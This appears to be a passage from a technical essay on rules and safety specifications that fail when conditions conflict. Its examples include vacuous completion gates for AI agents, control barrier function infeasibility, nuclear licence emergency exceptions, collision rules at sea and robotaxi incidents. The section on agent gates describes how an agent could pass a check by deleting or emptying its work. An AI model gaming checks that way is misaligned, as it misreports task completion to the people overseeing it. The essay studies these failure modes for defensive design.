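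|1 − (f(0) + f′(0)z + … + f⁽ᵐ⁾(0)zᵐ/m!) / f(0)| ≤ C|z|ᵐ⁺¹

for every m and every z in the disk. For f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1, this reduces to |z| ≤ C|z|², which fails for any fixed C once z is close enough to 0. The Lean version was a faithful translation of a false claim, and every judge accepted it. A check that evaluated the formula at particular numbers found the error. The claim could never have gained a proof in Lean, whereas the contradictory version of entry 7.13.5 had one.

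Mei and Douglas therefore combine the methods. On 471 statements from their own project, the combination accepted 105, of which 5 were wrong. GPT-5.5 as the sole judge accepted 178, of which 28 were wrong. But the combination made more work for reviewers, because it also flagged 45% of the correct statements, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5 alone.

### Agent checks that pass when there is nothing to check

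The conditions, or gates, that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task can fail in a similar way. For example, "every test passes" is true when there are no tests. The condition holds because there is nothing to check, rather than because the hypotheses conflict.

*Bounded Loops* calls a gate vacuous if it passes when the agent's work is absent or empty. An agent can then finish the task by deleting the work. One of the paper's gates checked that an account book balanced and that every transaction had a category. An empty book satisfied both conditions. The instructions prohibited deleting rows, but the gate did not enforce this.

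Another gate was meant to catch invented legal citations. It searched the document for citations to the law reports on a reference list and checked each citation it found. When a document cited an invented case from a report not on the list, the gate found no citations to check and passed the document.

The researchers tested the gates for 57 kinds of agent task in their own published software by damaging finished work in ways whose effect they knew in advance. They recorded 47 defects:

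| Defect | Number |
|---|---|
| The gate accepted damaged work | 20 |
| It still accepted damaged work after a partial repair | 14 |
| It reported that it could not run when it should have rejected the work | 11 |
| It rejected acceptable work | 2 |

The paper classes all 47 defects as vacuity, but defects that reject acceptable work do not fit its definition. One gate could have several defects, so the count does not mean that 47 of the 57 gates were faulty. The clearest rate comes from the researchers' test suite, where 14 of 2,811 test functions, or about 0.5%, could pass because there was nothing to test. Three of these were security checks on the tools available to an agent, and they still passed when the researchers removed all the tools.

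The usual repair is to check first that the work exists. The gate for the account book now has a list of the original transactions and fails if any is missing. After the repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged pieces of work. But the researchers had used the same damaged work to find the defects, so they tested the unchanged gates on new kinds of damage. The gates accepted 23.3% of the work damaged in these new ways.

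## Controllers left with no permitted action

A controller can reach a state where its rules permit no action, even if the rules are consistent and a verifier has tested each one properly. Premise 3, that a permitted action exists in every state the system reaches, is then false. A controller's constraints are feasible in a state if at least one available action satisfies all of them. If none does, the system uses its fallback, which might be to brake, repeat the last command or hand over to a person.

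### Control barrier functions

Engineers often write such constraints with control barrier functions. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) sets out their standard form. The state x describes the system at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of several cars. The input u is what the controller can set. The designer picks a function h that is zero or positive in acceptable states and negative in all others. For a car that must stay at least 5 metres behind another, h could be the gap minus 5 metres.

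Let ḣ(x, u) be the rate at which h changes. Then h is a control barrier function if, in every state under consideration, some available input satisfies

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(h) = γh, where the constant γ is called the gain. When h is large, the inequality lets it fall quickly. As h approaches zero, it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. Under mild technical conditions, a system that starts in an acceptable state and always obeys the inequality stays in acceptable states.

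The inequality usually works as a filter on another controller. That controller proposes an input k(x), and the filter solves a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared cost and linear constraints:

minimise ½‖u − k(x)‖² over the available inputs u, subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The solution is the permitted input nearest to the proposed one, so the filter changes nothing if the proposal is already permitted. The program has one inequality per rule, and it has a solution only if some input satisfies them all.

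### A car between two others

Suppose a car drives in a single lane between two others. The car ahead, the leader, drives at a constant 10 m/s, and the car behind, the follower, drives at a constant 14 m/s. Both gaps are 12 metres. The controller sets the middle car's speed v directly and must keep each gap at or above a margin of d metres. The gain is 0.5 per second.

The front gap shrinks at v − 10 metres per second, and the rear gap at 14 − v. The two barrier inequalities are therefore

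v ≤ 10 + 0.5(12 − d) and v ≥ 14 − 0.5(12 − d).

| Margin d | Highest speed the front rule allows | Lowest speed the rear rule allows | Permitted speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 13.5 m/s | 10.5 m/s | 10.5 to 13.5 m/s |
| 8 m | 12 m/s | 12 m/s | 12 m/s only |
| 10 m | 11 m/s | 13 m/s | none |

Raising the margin from 5 to 10 metres tightens the rules, because any car that keeps 10-metre gaps also keeps 5-metre gaps. But it leaves the controller with no permitted speed, even though both gaps are still 2 metres larger than the new margin. The car could obey the front rule by slowing to 11 m/s or the rear rule by speeding up to 13 m/s, but it cannot do both.

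The outcome depends on the fallback. Stopping may not be safe. If the car could stop instantly, the vehicle behind would cover the 12 metres between them in 0.86 seconds, leaving its driver almost no time to react.

The 5-metre margin only postpones the problem. Whatever the middle car does, the two gaps together shrink by 4 metres every second, because any distance it adds to one gap is taken from the other. The car has a permitted speed until the gaps total less than 18 metres. They start at a total of 24 metres, so this takes 1.5 seconds, during which the car can obey both rules by driving at 12 m/s.

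The follower can use that time to brake. If its driver takes one second to react and then slows by 4 m/s every second, the follower matches the leader's speed after two seconds. The gaps then total 18 metres and stop shrinking, and the middle car has had a permitted speed throughout.

A higher gain would also help, because it lets the car approach the margin faster. With a 10-metre margin and a gain of 1 per second, the rules permit 12 m/s at the start. But if both gaps shrink to exactly 10 metres, the rules require a speed that is both at most 10 m/s and at least 14 m/s, whatever the gain. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test, for a class of linear systems, that separates conflicts a higher gain can remove from those that require a new design.

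### When several barriers are compatible

Barrier constraints are compatible in a state if one input satisfies all of them. In *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025) test for this without trying any inputs. The test multiplies each inequality by a weight of zero or more, with the weights chosen so that the input cancels when the inequalities are added. If any such choice of weights produces a false statement, the constraints conflict; otherwise, they are compatible.

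Adding the two inequalities for the middle car cancels v and leaves 4 ≤ 12 − d, which holds only if the margin d is at most 8 metres.

Cohen and colleagues' main result covers systems that must keep several quantities between fixed lower and upper limits. They prove that the constraints are always compatible if the system has as many inputs as quantities to control and can steer each quantity independently. The two limits on the same quantity cannot conflict, because there is always room between them. The result does not cover the two-gap example because the limits on the middle car's position are not fixed. The leader sets one limit and the follower sets the other, and the follower's limit is moving towards the leader's.

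The result also assumes that inputs can be as large as necessary. Real engines and brakes have limits, which can leave no permitted action even when there is only one rule. In an example from Mousavi and colleagues, a mass moves along a line, and the controller can accelerate it by at most 2 units in either direction. One rule requires position plus velocity plus 1 to be at least zero. At position 2 and velocity −2.8, the sum is 0.2, which satisfies the rule. But with a gain of 1, the barrier inequality requires an acceleration of at least 2.6, which is more than the controller can apply.

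They removed this state by tightening another rule, which keeps the position at or above −1. Acceleration affects position only through velocity, so the rule needs two gains, the first of which limits how fast the mass may approach the boundary. At position 2, the boundary is 3 units away, so a first gain of 1 allows a speed of up to 3 towards it. Halving the gain lowers the limit to 1.5, which excludes a mass moving at 2.8.

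Mousavi and colleagues proved that, after this change, a final gain of 7/19 or more, used for all five rules in the example, leaves a permitted acceleration in every remaining state. A system that starts in one of those states always has a permitted action. A stricter rule can therefore restore feasibility if it makes the controller slow down while it still can. In the two-gap example, by contrast, the larger margin tightened the requirement when the controller already had no room to comply.

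Mousavi, Tan and Ames (2026), in *From Vertices to Convex Hulls*, check compatibility at the corners of a region of states and extend the result to the whole region, provided the constraints have a suitable mathematical shape. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) defines barriers as compatible only if, in every acceptable state, some input within the system's limits satisfies all of them. In both cases, the designer has to establish compatibility, because barriers that are each sound on their own may still be incompatible.

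Margins for uncertainty can make it more likely that a controller has no permitted action. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) adds margins both to a safety constraint and to a constraint that drives the system towards its goal. The margins are largest at the start and increase the effort the controller needs, so the paper lists them, along with input limits, among the causes of infeasibility. Its guarantee applies only if the quadratic program is feasible in every state considered, which the paper has to assume.

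### Acting before the options run out

An ordinary filter detects a conflict only once no permitted input is left. *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Yang and He, 2026) measures how close a controller is to that point. For each available input, the method calculates how much room is left in the tightest constraint. The joint-feasibility margin is the largest of these values, and it is negative exactly when no permitted input exists.

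With a 5-metre margin between the cars, the middle car's best speed is 12 m/s, which satisfies each rule with 1.5 m/s to spare. This 1.5 m/s is the joint-feasibility margin, and it falls by 1 m/s every second, reaching zero after 1.5 seconds. With a 10-metre margin between the cars, the joint-feasibility margin is −1 m/s from the start.

Yang and He's controller uses this measure to change course early:

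1. It computes the command that the ordinary filter would give and the command that leaves the most room now.
2. It considers nine evenly spaced commands, from the first to the second.
3. For each one, it predicts the joint-feasibility margin half a second later.
4. It picks the command closest to the ordinary one whose predicted margin is above a chosen threshold. If none is, it picks the command with the largest predicted margin.

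The simulation used four drones, one of which, the leader, flew to a stationary vessel at sea. Each drone had to stay within communication range (850 metres) of its assigned neighbours and at least 10 metres from every other drone, and could accelerate by at most 4 m/s² along each axis. The task was complete once the leader had stayed within 50 metres of the vessel for 30 seconds.

| | Nearer vessel (1,097 m offshore) | Farther vessel (1,219 m offshore) |
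|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, runs completed | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Filter with early action, runs completed | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Early interventions per run | 0 | 30 to 35 |

With the farther vessel, the ordinary filter ran out of permitted accelerations after about 32 seconds in every run. The affected drone was then 825 to 832 metres from the fixed station it had to stay in contact with, still within the range limit. The new controller first intervened one or two seconds before the ordinary filter failed.

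The runs with the ordinary filter stop when the filter becomes infeasible, so they do not show whether a drone would have lost contact. The 20 starting positions were small variations on a single scenario, without wind or other disturbances. Because the controller looks only one step ahead, it cannot guarantee that a permitted action will exist later.

### Keeping an escape in reserve

A stronger guarantee requires the designer to plan an escape in advance. Ames and colleagues describe a method that starts from an evasive manoeuvre, such as swerving or braking hard. The designer defines h(x) as the smallest safety margin the system would have if it performed this manoeuvre from state x onwards. A state counts as safe only if the manoeuvre would keep the system within its limits from then on, so the manoeuvre is a permitted action in every safe state.

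Requiring that the controller can always avoid a future collision makes the set of safe states smaller. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can slow by at most 5 m/s every second needs 40 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, the car has not hit anything, but its state is already outside the safe set. The controller must start braking while the obstacle is at least 40 metres away.

Predictive controllers can similarly keep a fallback available. Such a controller plans a series of inputs over a short horizon, applies the first and then plans again. Its constraints are recursively feasible if the existence of a plan now ensures that a plan will exist at the next step. Designers commonly achieve this by requiring every plan to end in a terminal set, a set of states in which a known backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. At the next step, the controller can drop the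 first input from the old plan and add one step of the backup controller at the end, so it always has at least one valid plan.

This rules out any action from which no plan reaches the terminal set in time, even if the action might have turned out well. This also depends on the model, because a disturbance the model excludes can invalidate the backup plan. Rousseas, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility Analysis and Constraint Selection in Optimization-Based Controllers*, say that guaranteeing recursive feasibility remains a challenge.

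The middle car has no terminal set if its neighbours keep their speeds forever, because the gaps ahead of and behind it total zero after six seconds whatever it does. A predictive controller could guarantee safety only by assuming that the follower will brake. If the follower does not brake, the guarantee no longer applies, just as the beam room's specification required nothing more of its controller once an alarm had followed a start request.

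### Relaxing or dropping constraints

If a designer cannot ensure feasibility, the controller needs instructions for what to do when no action satisfies every constraint. One method adds a slack variable to a constraint. The controller may then violate the constraint, but any violation adds a penalty to the cost that the quadratic program minimises.

The standard program that Ames and colleagues describe puts slack only on the goal of reaching a target and keeps the safety constraint hard, so the system may progress more slowly to stay safe. This resolves conflicts between progress and safety, but not between two safety rules.

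Some designers therefore add slack to the safety constraints too. The program then always has a solution, but the solution may not be safe, as *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Zinage and Bakolas, 2025) points out. The paper proposes combining the safety rules, the goal and the input limits in a single function, and proves that the program is feasible if such a function exists.

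With a 10-metre margin and equal, heavy penalties on both rules, slack would make the middle car drive at about 12 m/s. It would break each rule by 1 m/s, and both gaps would shrink to 10 metres after one second. This is far better than an instant stop because it gives the follower more time to brake. But the filter no longer guarantees the 10 metres, and the result depends on the penalties. If the penalties are too light and the car's own controller proposes 15 m/s, the speed will move towards 15 m/s and bring the car closer to the leader.

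Rousseas and colleagues raise another objection, that slack can make a controller violate many constraints slightly when it could have satisfied most of them in full. Their alternative, constraint selection, divides the constraints into hard ones, which the controller always enforces, and soft ones, some of which it drops completely when constraints conflict.

Finding the largest set of compatible constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Rousseas and colleagues therefore estimate how much each constraint contributes to the conflict and use those estimates to decide which to drop. In simulations, their method performed about as well as existing ones and needed less computation.

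Constraint selection leaves the dropped rules unprotected. It also assumes that the hard constraints are always feasible together, so it cannot resolve a conflict between two hard safety rules. If both gap rules are soft, the middle car can satisfy the front rule by driving at 11 m/s, but the follower then closes in at 3 m/s. It can instead satisfy the rear rule by driving at 13 m/s, but it then closes in on the leader at 3 m/s. Each choice satisfies one rule, so counting satisfied rules gives no reason to prefer either.

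### Ranking the rules

When rules conflict, ranking them lets a controller follow the one with higher priority. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe such a system for nuTonomy's self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They reject the idea of infeasibility because a car must choose the least catastrophic option even when every outcome is terrible.

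In this system, a rule gives each possible outcome a score, with zero for full compliance and higher scores for worse violations. A rule for a speed limit of 45 km/h could score the time spent above the limit. If it instead gave every violation a score of 1, a car that had to exceed the limit briefly would not improve its score by slowing down again. A rule against hitting people could score the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car brakes even when it cannot avoid the collision.

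A rulebook is a finite set of such rules with priorities between them. Some pairs of rules may have equal priority, and others no defined order. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less. When the rules form a single list from most to least important, this means comparing two outcomes on the first rule and moving down the list only to break ties. Minimum-violation planning, which searches for the path that breaks the rules least, ranks paths in the same way.

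Suppose a car is moving too fast to stop before an obstacle but could avoid it by crossing a double line. If the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, the car crosses. If another car is coming the other way in that lane, both options end in a collision. Censi and colleagues suggest ranking the avoidance of collisions that would be the car's fault above the avoidance of those caused by others, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle.

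That ranking has a drawback that the example does not show. A lower rule only breaks ties, so any reduction in collisions for which the car is at fault outweighs any increase in other collisions. A car that follows the rulebook correctly could therefore choose a much worse crash over a minor one for which it would be to blame, because the rulebook ranks liability above harm.

Adding a rule to a rulebook can't leave the car without an option, but Censi and colleagues call it "potentially destructive". A rule with the lowest priority is harmless because it only breaks ties between outcomes that all the other rules rate equally. A rule placed higher can reverse choices the car made before the rule was added. If the designer put a new ban on crossing double lines above the rule against collisions, the car would hit an obstacle that it used to avoid by crossing them.

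*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) turns 19 driving objectives into formal rules with priorities. It describes a Waymo car that swerved out of its lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it, and a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Both cars broke a rule about their position on the road, the Waymo to avoid hitting someone and the Tesla for its passengers' comfort. Whether breaking the rule was right depends on what the car gained, which a list of rules without priorities does not record.

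Prioritising rules is not enough if the scores are badly chosen. Chang and colleagues consider two ways to score a car that passes too close to others. One takes the largest shortfall in distance, which penalises a single very close pass most heavily. The other adds up all the shortfalls, which penalises a drive with many slightly close passes. Switching from one score to the other can therefore reverse the ranking of two drives even if the priorities stay the same. The researchers found that their rules agreed well with a public dataset of human judgments about driving.

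A planner with ranked rules can always choose an action, but it cannot guarantee that it will follow any particular rule. Earlier approaches to unrealizable specifications made a similar tradeoff by dividing requirements into hard and desirable ones.

### The freezing robot

A safety filter can bring a robot to a permanent halt at the edge of its safe set even when the constraints always leave it a permitted action. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) studies how this happens. The permitted input nearest to the desired one keeps the robot where it is, so it stays safe but never reaches its goal.

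Crowds can have a similar effect on path-planning robots. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the freezing robot problem in 2010. Trautman explains in his thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013), that once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary evasive manoeuvres, although a workable path usually exists.

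Uncertain predictions can make a robot freeze, but Trautman shows that it can also freeze when it knows exactly where each person would otherwise go. If the robot predicts each person's movements separately, its uncertainty grows with time until the places where someone might be cover the whole room. Many researchers therefore tried to improve the predictions or limit the uncertainty. Those fixes don't prevent freezing when people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, because their predicted paths leave no gap, although they would have moved apart to let it through.

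Evasive manoeuvres can also be dangerous. In one cafeteria run that Trautman describes, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

Trautman's reply is to include cooperation in the prediction. The method works in repeated steps:

1. The robot estimates the probable paths of each person, and of itself, from their movements so far and their likely goals.
2. It considers combinations of these paths and makes a combination less probable if it brings any two of the people, or a person and the robot, too close together at the same moment.
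3. It finds the most probable combination, takes one step along its own path and repeats the process with new observations.

In the second step, other people's paths can change as well as the robot's, so the most probable combination may be one in which two people move apart and the robot passes between them.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the method in a university cafeteria at lunchtime and reported the results in a paper that shares the thesis's main title. Over about three months, they completed 488 runs, using one of several planners to steer the robot in some and a person in others. The robot had to cross 6 metres of floor between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. Customers in dense crowds barely noticed the first version of the robot, so the researchers gave it a body the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

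The fullest version of the cooperative planner performed about as well as the human operator in crowds of nearly one person per square metre. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A third planner, which used a common method for reacting to nearby obstacles, failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

The planner without cooperation was based on the more pessimistic assumption that nobody would make room for the robot, so it had fewer acceptable paths to choose from. It was also less safe. This is direct evidence that ruling out more actions can increase danger, though it comes from one robot in one room. A researcher also had to stay within a few metres of the robot in case it needed an emergency stop, which probably affected how the crowd behaved.

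The cooperative planner assumes that people will behave as its model predicts, which Trautman and colleagues acknowledge is presumably untrue. If someone looking at a phone does not step aside, the robot may be heading for a gap that never opens. New observations at each step let the robot correct the mistake if it still has time to stop or turn.

Later researchers developed other ways to keep robots moving. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns by trial and error, to train a navigation policy that takes coordination with people into account. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) has the robot predict where it would freeze or get in people's way and steer around that area while it still can, like the drones that changed course before the ordinary filter failed.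 In difficult scenarios, this reduced freezing by more than 80% compared with earlier methods.

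## Rules that forbid the action an emergency requires

In 1982, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed letting nuclear power plants break the terms of their licences in an emergency. At the time, its regulations did not allow any departure from a licence condition or a technical specification. Technical specifications are the part of a licence that sets a plant's operating limits and the steps its crew must take if equipment fails. The NRC wrote that absolute compliance in an emergency "can be a barrier to effective protective action".

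A crew in this position can obey every rule, unlike the car caught between two others, but obeying causes harm. Premise 4 therefore requires a specification to count the harm of not acting. A specification that leaves this out may forbid corrective actions, which reduce harm already under way or about to occur. Examples include closing a valve during a reactor accident and helping a defender during a cyberattack.

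The NRC's example came from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in which part of a reactor core melted. Reactors of this type have accumulators, which are tanks of emergency cooling water pressurized with nitrogen gas. During the accident, the crew needed to isolate the tanks while the cooling system was still at substantial pressure, to keep nitrogen out of the core. Nobody had foreseen this need during licensing, and the technical specifications prohibited it. The ban makes sense in normal operation, because an isolated tank cannot cool the core. The proposal does not report whether the ban made the accident worse.

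The NRC expected other conflicts of this kind. Several failures at once could make two emergency procedures conflict, or create a situation that neither covered. An accident could unfold differently from the one a procedure was written for. A routine equipment test could fall due during an emergency and either distract the crew or take equipment out of use when they needed it.

### The emergency exception for US reactors

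The final rule, which the NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) dates to April 1983, is now section 50.54(x) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code, a company may depart from its reactor licence if four conditions hold:

1. There is an emergency.
2. The action is reasonable.
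3. Public health and safety need the action immediately.
4. No action is immediately apparent that would comply with the licence and give adequate or equivalent protection.

The fourth condition depends on what was apparent at the time. On this wording, the crew still acted lawfully even if a later investigation finds a permitted action that would have worked, as long as nobody could readily see it then.

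Section 50.54(y) also requires a licensed senior operator to approve the departure before anyone carries it out. At a plant that has permanently shut down, a certified fuel handler may approve it instead. The NRC explained in 2008 that these are only the lowest-ranking people who may give approval. If more senior managers are available, the decision passes to them, even if they do not hold an operator's licence.

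A review group on the lessons of Three Mile Island had recommended that the most senior people available from both the company and the NRC agree to any departure. The NRC decided against requiring its own agreement because there might be no time to get it, its staff at the plant might not be qualified to judge the action, and the requirement would shift responsibility for safety from the company to the regulator. One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, wanted a senior operator to decide, because he understood that ordinary reactor operators had no training or testing on the basis and importance of the technical specifications.

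The proposal also required the company to telephone the NRC, before acting if time allowed and otherwise as soon as possible afterwards. The NRC would review each use of the rule and could ask for a written explanation. It would penalise a departure only if it was unreasonable in the circumstances. The exception did not apply if there was time to amend the licence or if the existing procedures fitted the situation.

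*Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1982) records that the commissioners voted without opposition to publish the proposal. Two of them, Ahearne and Asselstine, objected that it gave companies little guidance on when they could depart from the rules and gave NRC staff no standards for deciding whether to penalise companies that did. The Commission adopted this criticism, but the final text still leaves "emergency" and "reasonable" to judgment. The NRC has nevertheless kept the exception for more than 40 years, and its newer licensing rules for reactors repeat it almost word for word (eCFR, *Facility licensee requirements*).

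### When a required shutdown adds risk

A rule can also increase risk when there is no emergency. Technical specifications often require a nuclear plant to shut down if it doesn't repair a piece of equipment within a fixed time. But the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023) states that a reactor is safest either running at power or fully shut down, and that moving between the two can increase risk.

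Suppose a pump needs two more days of repair than the specification allows. The company can comply by shutting the reactor down and restarting it later, or it can keep the reactor running for two days without the pump. Section 50.54(x) does not apply, because nothing threatens the public immediately. The company can ask the NRC for a notice of enforcement discretion, in which the NRC agrees not to enforce the requirement for a limited time but does not change the licence.

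One measure that the NRC uses to judge such requests is the added probability of damage to the reactor core:

added probability = (F₁ − F₀) × T

Here F₁ is the expected frequency of core damage with the equipment out of service, F₀ is the frequency with it working, and T is the length of the extension. As a made-up example, suppose losing the pump raises the frequency from 1 to 5 in 100,000 per year. Two days without it then add 4/100,000 × 2/365, or about 1 in 4.6 million, to the probability of core damage. If shutting down and restarting would add more risk than that, complying with the rule makes the plant less safe.

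The calculation includes the risk of shutting down, which the original rule left out. If a specification includes only the risk of running without the pump, shutting down will always look safer. The NRC's manual requires the company to show that the extension brings no net increase in radiological risk, after measures such as posting fire watches or stopping other maintenance.

The NRC (1999) described enforcement discretion as suited to cases where strict compliance is "neither the correct nor the safest course to follow". Its guidance also covered severe weather, when people may urgently need a plant's electricity. Staff could then weigh the danger to the public of losing that power against the radiological risk of running the plant outside its licence.

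The guidance included several safeguards against abuse. A company could make its request by telephone, on a recorded line, but had to follow up in writing within 24 hours. An NRC regional office could grant at most 14 days. Staff had to look closely at repeated requests and at problems that better planning could have avoided, and they could still penalise the company for whatever had caused the problem.

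### Collision rules at sea

Sailors have a similar exception. The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) specify which ships must give way and how, but Rule 2(b) requires crews to consider special circumstances that "may make a departure from these Rules necessary to avoid immediate danger" (*COLREG*, 2026). The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) contains the same wording for US inland waters.

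Under Rule 2(a), nothing in the regulations excuses a crew that neglects a precaution required by good seamanship or by the special circumstances of the case. A captain who keeps to the rules while a collision develops can therefore be at fault for doing so.

Under Rule 17 of the international collision regulations, when two ships are on crossing courses and one must keep clear, the other, called the stand-on ship, must hold its course and speed. This makes the stand-on ship predictable, so the other can steer around it. But if the other ship does nothing, holding course leads to a collision, which is why the rule needs an exception.

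In *With Eyes Open into the Jaws of Death*, Bozzi (2024) describes the dilemma created by an earlier version of the rule, under which a court could find the stand-on ship at fault for turning away while the other ship could still avoid the collision alone. The current rule lets the stand-on ship act as soon as it becomes apparent that the other ship is not taking appropriate action, and requires it to act once the other ship alone can no longer prevent a collision.

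### Formalizing a departure rule

A human officer can recognise immediate danger without a definition, but an autonomous ship needs one. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, wrote a definition for encounters between two ships. They trained a simulated container ship by trial and error, and allowed it to choose only actions that complied with formal versions of the COLREGs. Their rules have an order of priority, like the rulebooks for self-driving cars. An emergency rule comes first, then the duties to give way, then the duty to hold course and speed. The emergency rule has the form

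G(emergency → (manoeuvre U resolved))

which requires the ship to begin an emergency manoeuvre whenever an emergency arises and to continue until it is over. The software detects an emergency in three steps:

1. It calculates every position that the other ship could reach within the next three minutes.
2. It calculates where its own ship would go if it held its course and speed.
3. It declares an emergency if the two ships could overlap at any moment.

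This gives "emergency" an exact meaning, but Krasowski and Althoff could not do the same for the manoeuvre. The ship should minimise the risk of collision, but the COLREGs do not specify what that means, so the researchers designed three manoeuvres themselves. The ship turns by 90 degrees if the other ship is approaching nearly head-on, and speeds up if the other is almost behind it and acceleration is certain to resolve the danger. Otherwise, it steers towards a point behind the other ship. Their proof covers when the ship switches to an emergency manoeuvre, but not whether that manoeuvre is the least risky.

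In computer-generated test encounters, the restricted ship never collided or broke a formal rule, and it reached its destination 86.3% of the time. A ship that was rewarded for following the rules, but could break them, reached its destination 90.7% of the time and collided in 2.85% of encounters. Stricter rules clearly improved safety here. However, those rules already contained an exception, since an emergency controller took over in about 6% of time steps, and the other ship kept a nearly constant course.

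Krasowski and Althoff left out encounters with three or more ships because the COLREGs can then require a ship to take conflicting actions, such as holding its course for one vessel and turning for another. The COLREGs do not specify how to resolve such conflicts. Their emergency rule resembles the second stage of Rule 17 more than the general permission in Rule 2(b).

Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025) address Rule 2 and encounters with several ships in *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*. Their method scores a simulated voyage from −1 to 1 on each rule, according to how far the ship was from breaking it. For Rule 2, they draw a region around each ship, sized by how well the ship can manoeuvre, and require that the regions never intersect.

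This formula specifies what a departure from the rules should achieve, but not when a ship may depart from them or which ones it may break. In the test scenario, the ship should turn right because one vessel is approaching head-on, but it should also hold its course because another is crossing its path. A ship that turns early could score well on Rule 2 and badly on Rule 17, because no formula cancels the duty to hold course when there is danger from elsewhere.

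Pedersen and colleagues formalize Rule 17's permission for the stand-on ship to turn, using the time left before the ships would meet. With their example limits, the stand-on ship must hold its course until the other is seven minutes away. It may then turn, and it must turn at five minutes. The other ship should never come within two minutes. They stress that suitable limits depend on the ship and the location.

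They also criticise Krasowski and Althoff's priorities, which put the duty to hold course last. With this order, a change in the other ship's direction can turn the stand-on ship into the one that must give way. Under Rule 13(d), however, an overtaking ship must keep clear until it is well past, even if the angle between the two ships changes. A priority order intended to resolve conflicts may therefore break a rule that already covers this case.

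### Waiting for confirmation in a blackout

A requirement to get approval can block an action as effectively as a ban. In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes how the company's robotaxis handled the outage. The cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation that they are making the safest choice.

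The cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that Saturday, and the number of requests rose sharply, creating a backlog. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo had introduced the checks out of caution when it had few cars on the road, and they had worked in smaller outages.

A hypothetical example shows how a harmless precaution can fail in this way. Suppose 20 people answer requests from cars and each request takes one minute, so the team can handle 1,200 an hour. At 300 requests an hour, cars hardly wait. If a blackout raises the number to 1,800 an hour, the backlog grows by 600 every hour. After one hour, a new request has 600 ahead of it and waits half an hour, even though each car is correctly following the same rule as before.

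The harm comes from many cars stopping at once, so a check on one car at one junction would not reveal it. In that check, stopping to ask looks safe compared with a mistaken crossing. A specification could account for that harm only if it described the fleet, the staff who answer and the traffic behind each car.

Waymo gave its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with fewer checks. It could also set a time limit on each request, but a car that received no answer would then have to cross the junction without the confirmation it had requested. As the streets became more congested, Waymo also suspended its service and had the cars pull over, in part to keep them out of the way of emergency vehicles.

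The account comes from the company whose cars were involved. It omits the number of requests and the length of the delays, and it describes congestion rather than injuries. It is good evidence that a confirmation rule can stop working when everyone needs confirmation at once, but it is not enough to establish how much danger this caused.

### A safe manoeuvre in the wrong state

A precaution also went wrong in an earlier robotaxi accident in San Francisco, but that one required the car to move rather than wait. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the accident from investigation reports that the robotaxi company Cruise commissioned.

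On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who then ended up in the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped with her underneath 1.78 seconds after the impact. It began to pull over to the side of the road 0.05 seconds later, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The car was pulling over to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a further crash. This is often sensible after a minor collision, because a car standing in a traffic lane is a hazard. But the software had classified the impact as a side collision and did not recognise that someone was under the car. The car stopped only because it detected a slipping wheel, and might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving.

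The emergency required the car to stay still, and no rule forbade that. Its designers had prescribed a manoeuvre that was safe in some states, but the car carried it out in a state where it was dangerous. An additional prohibition would have helped. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from the remote staff before moving again, because it had recent evidence that it might have hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her.

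That prohibition would have stopped the car if it had barred moving until the car established that nobody was underneath. Barring movement only when the car detected a person underneath would not have worked, because the car had not detected her. The first version makes the car wait when it is uncertain, as Waymo's checks did in the blackout.

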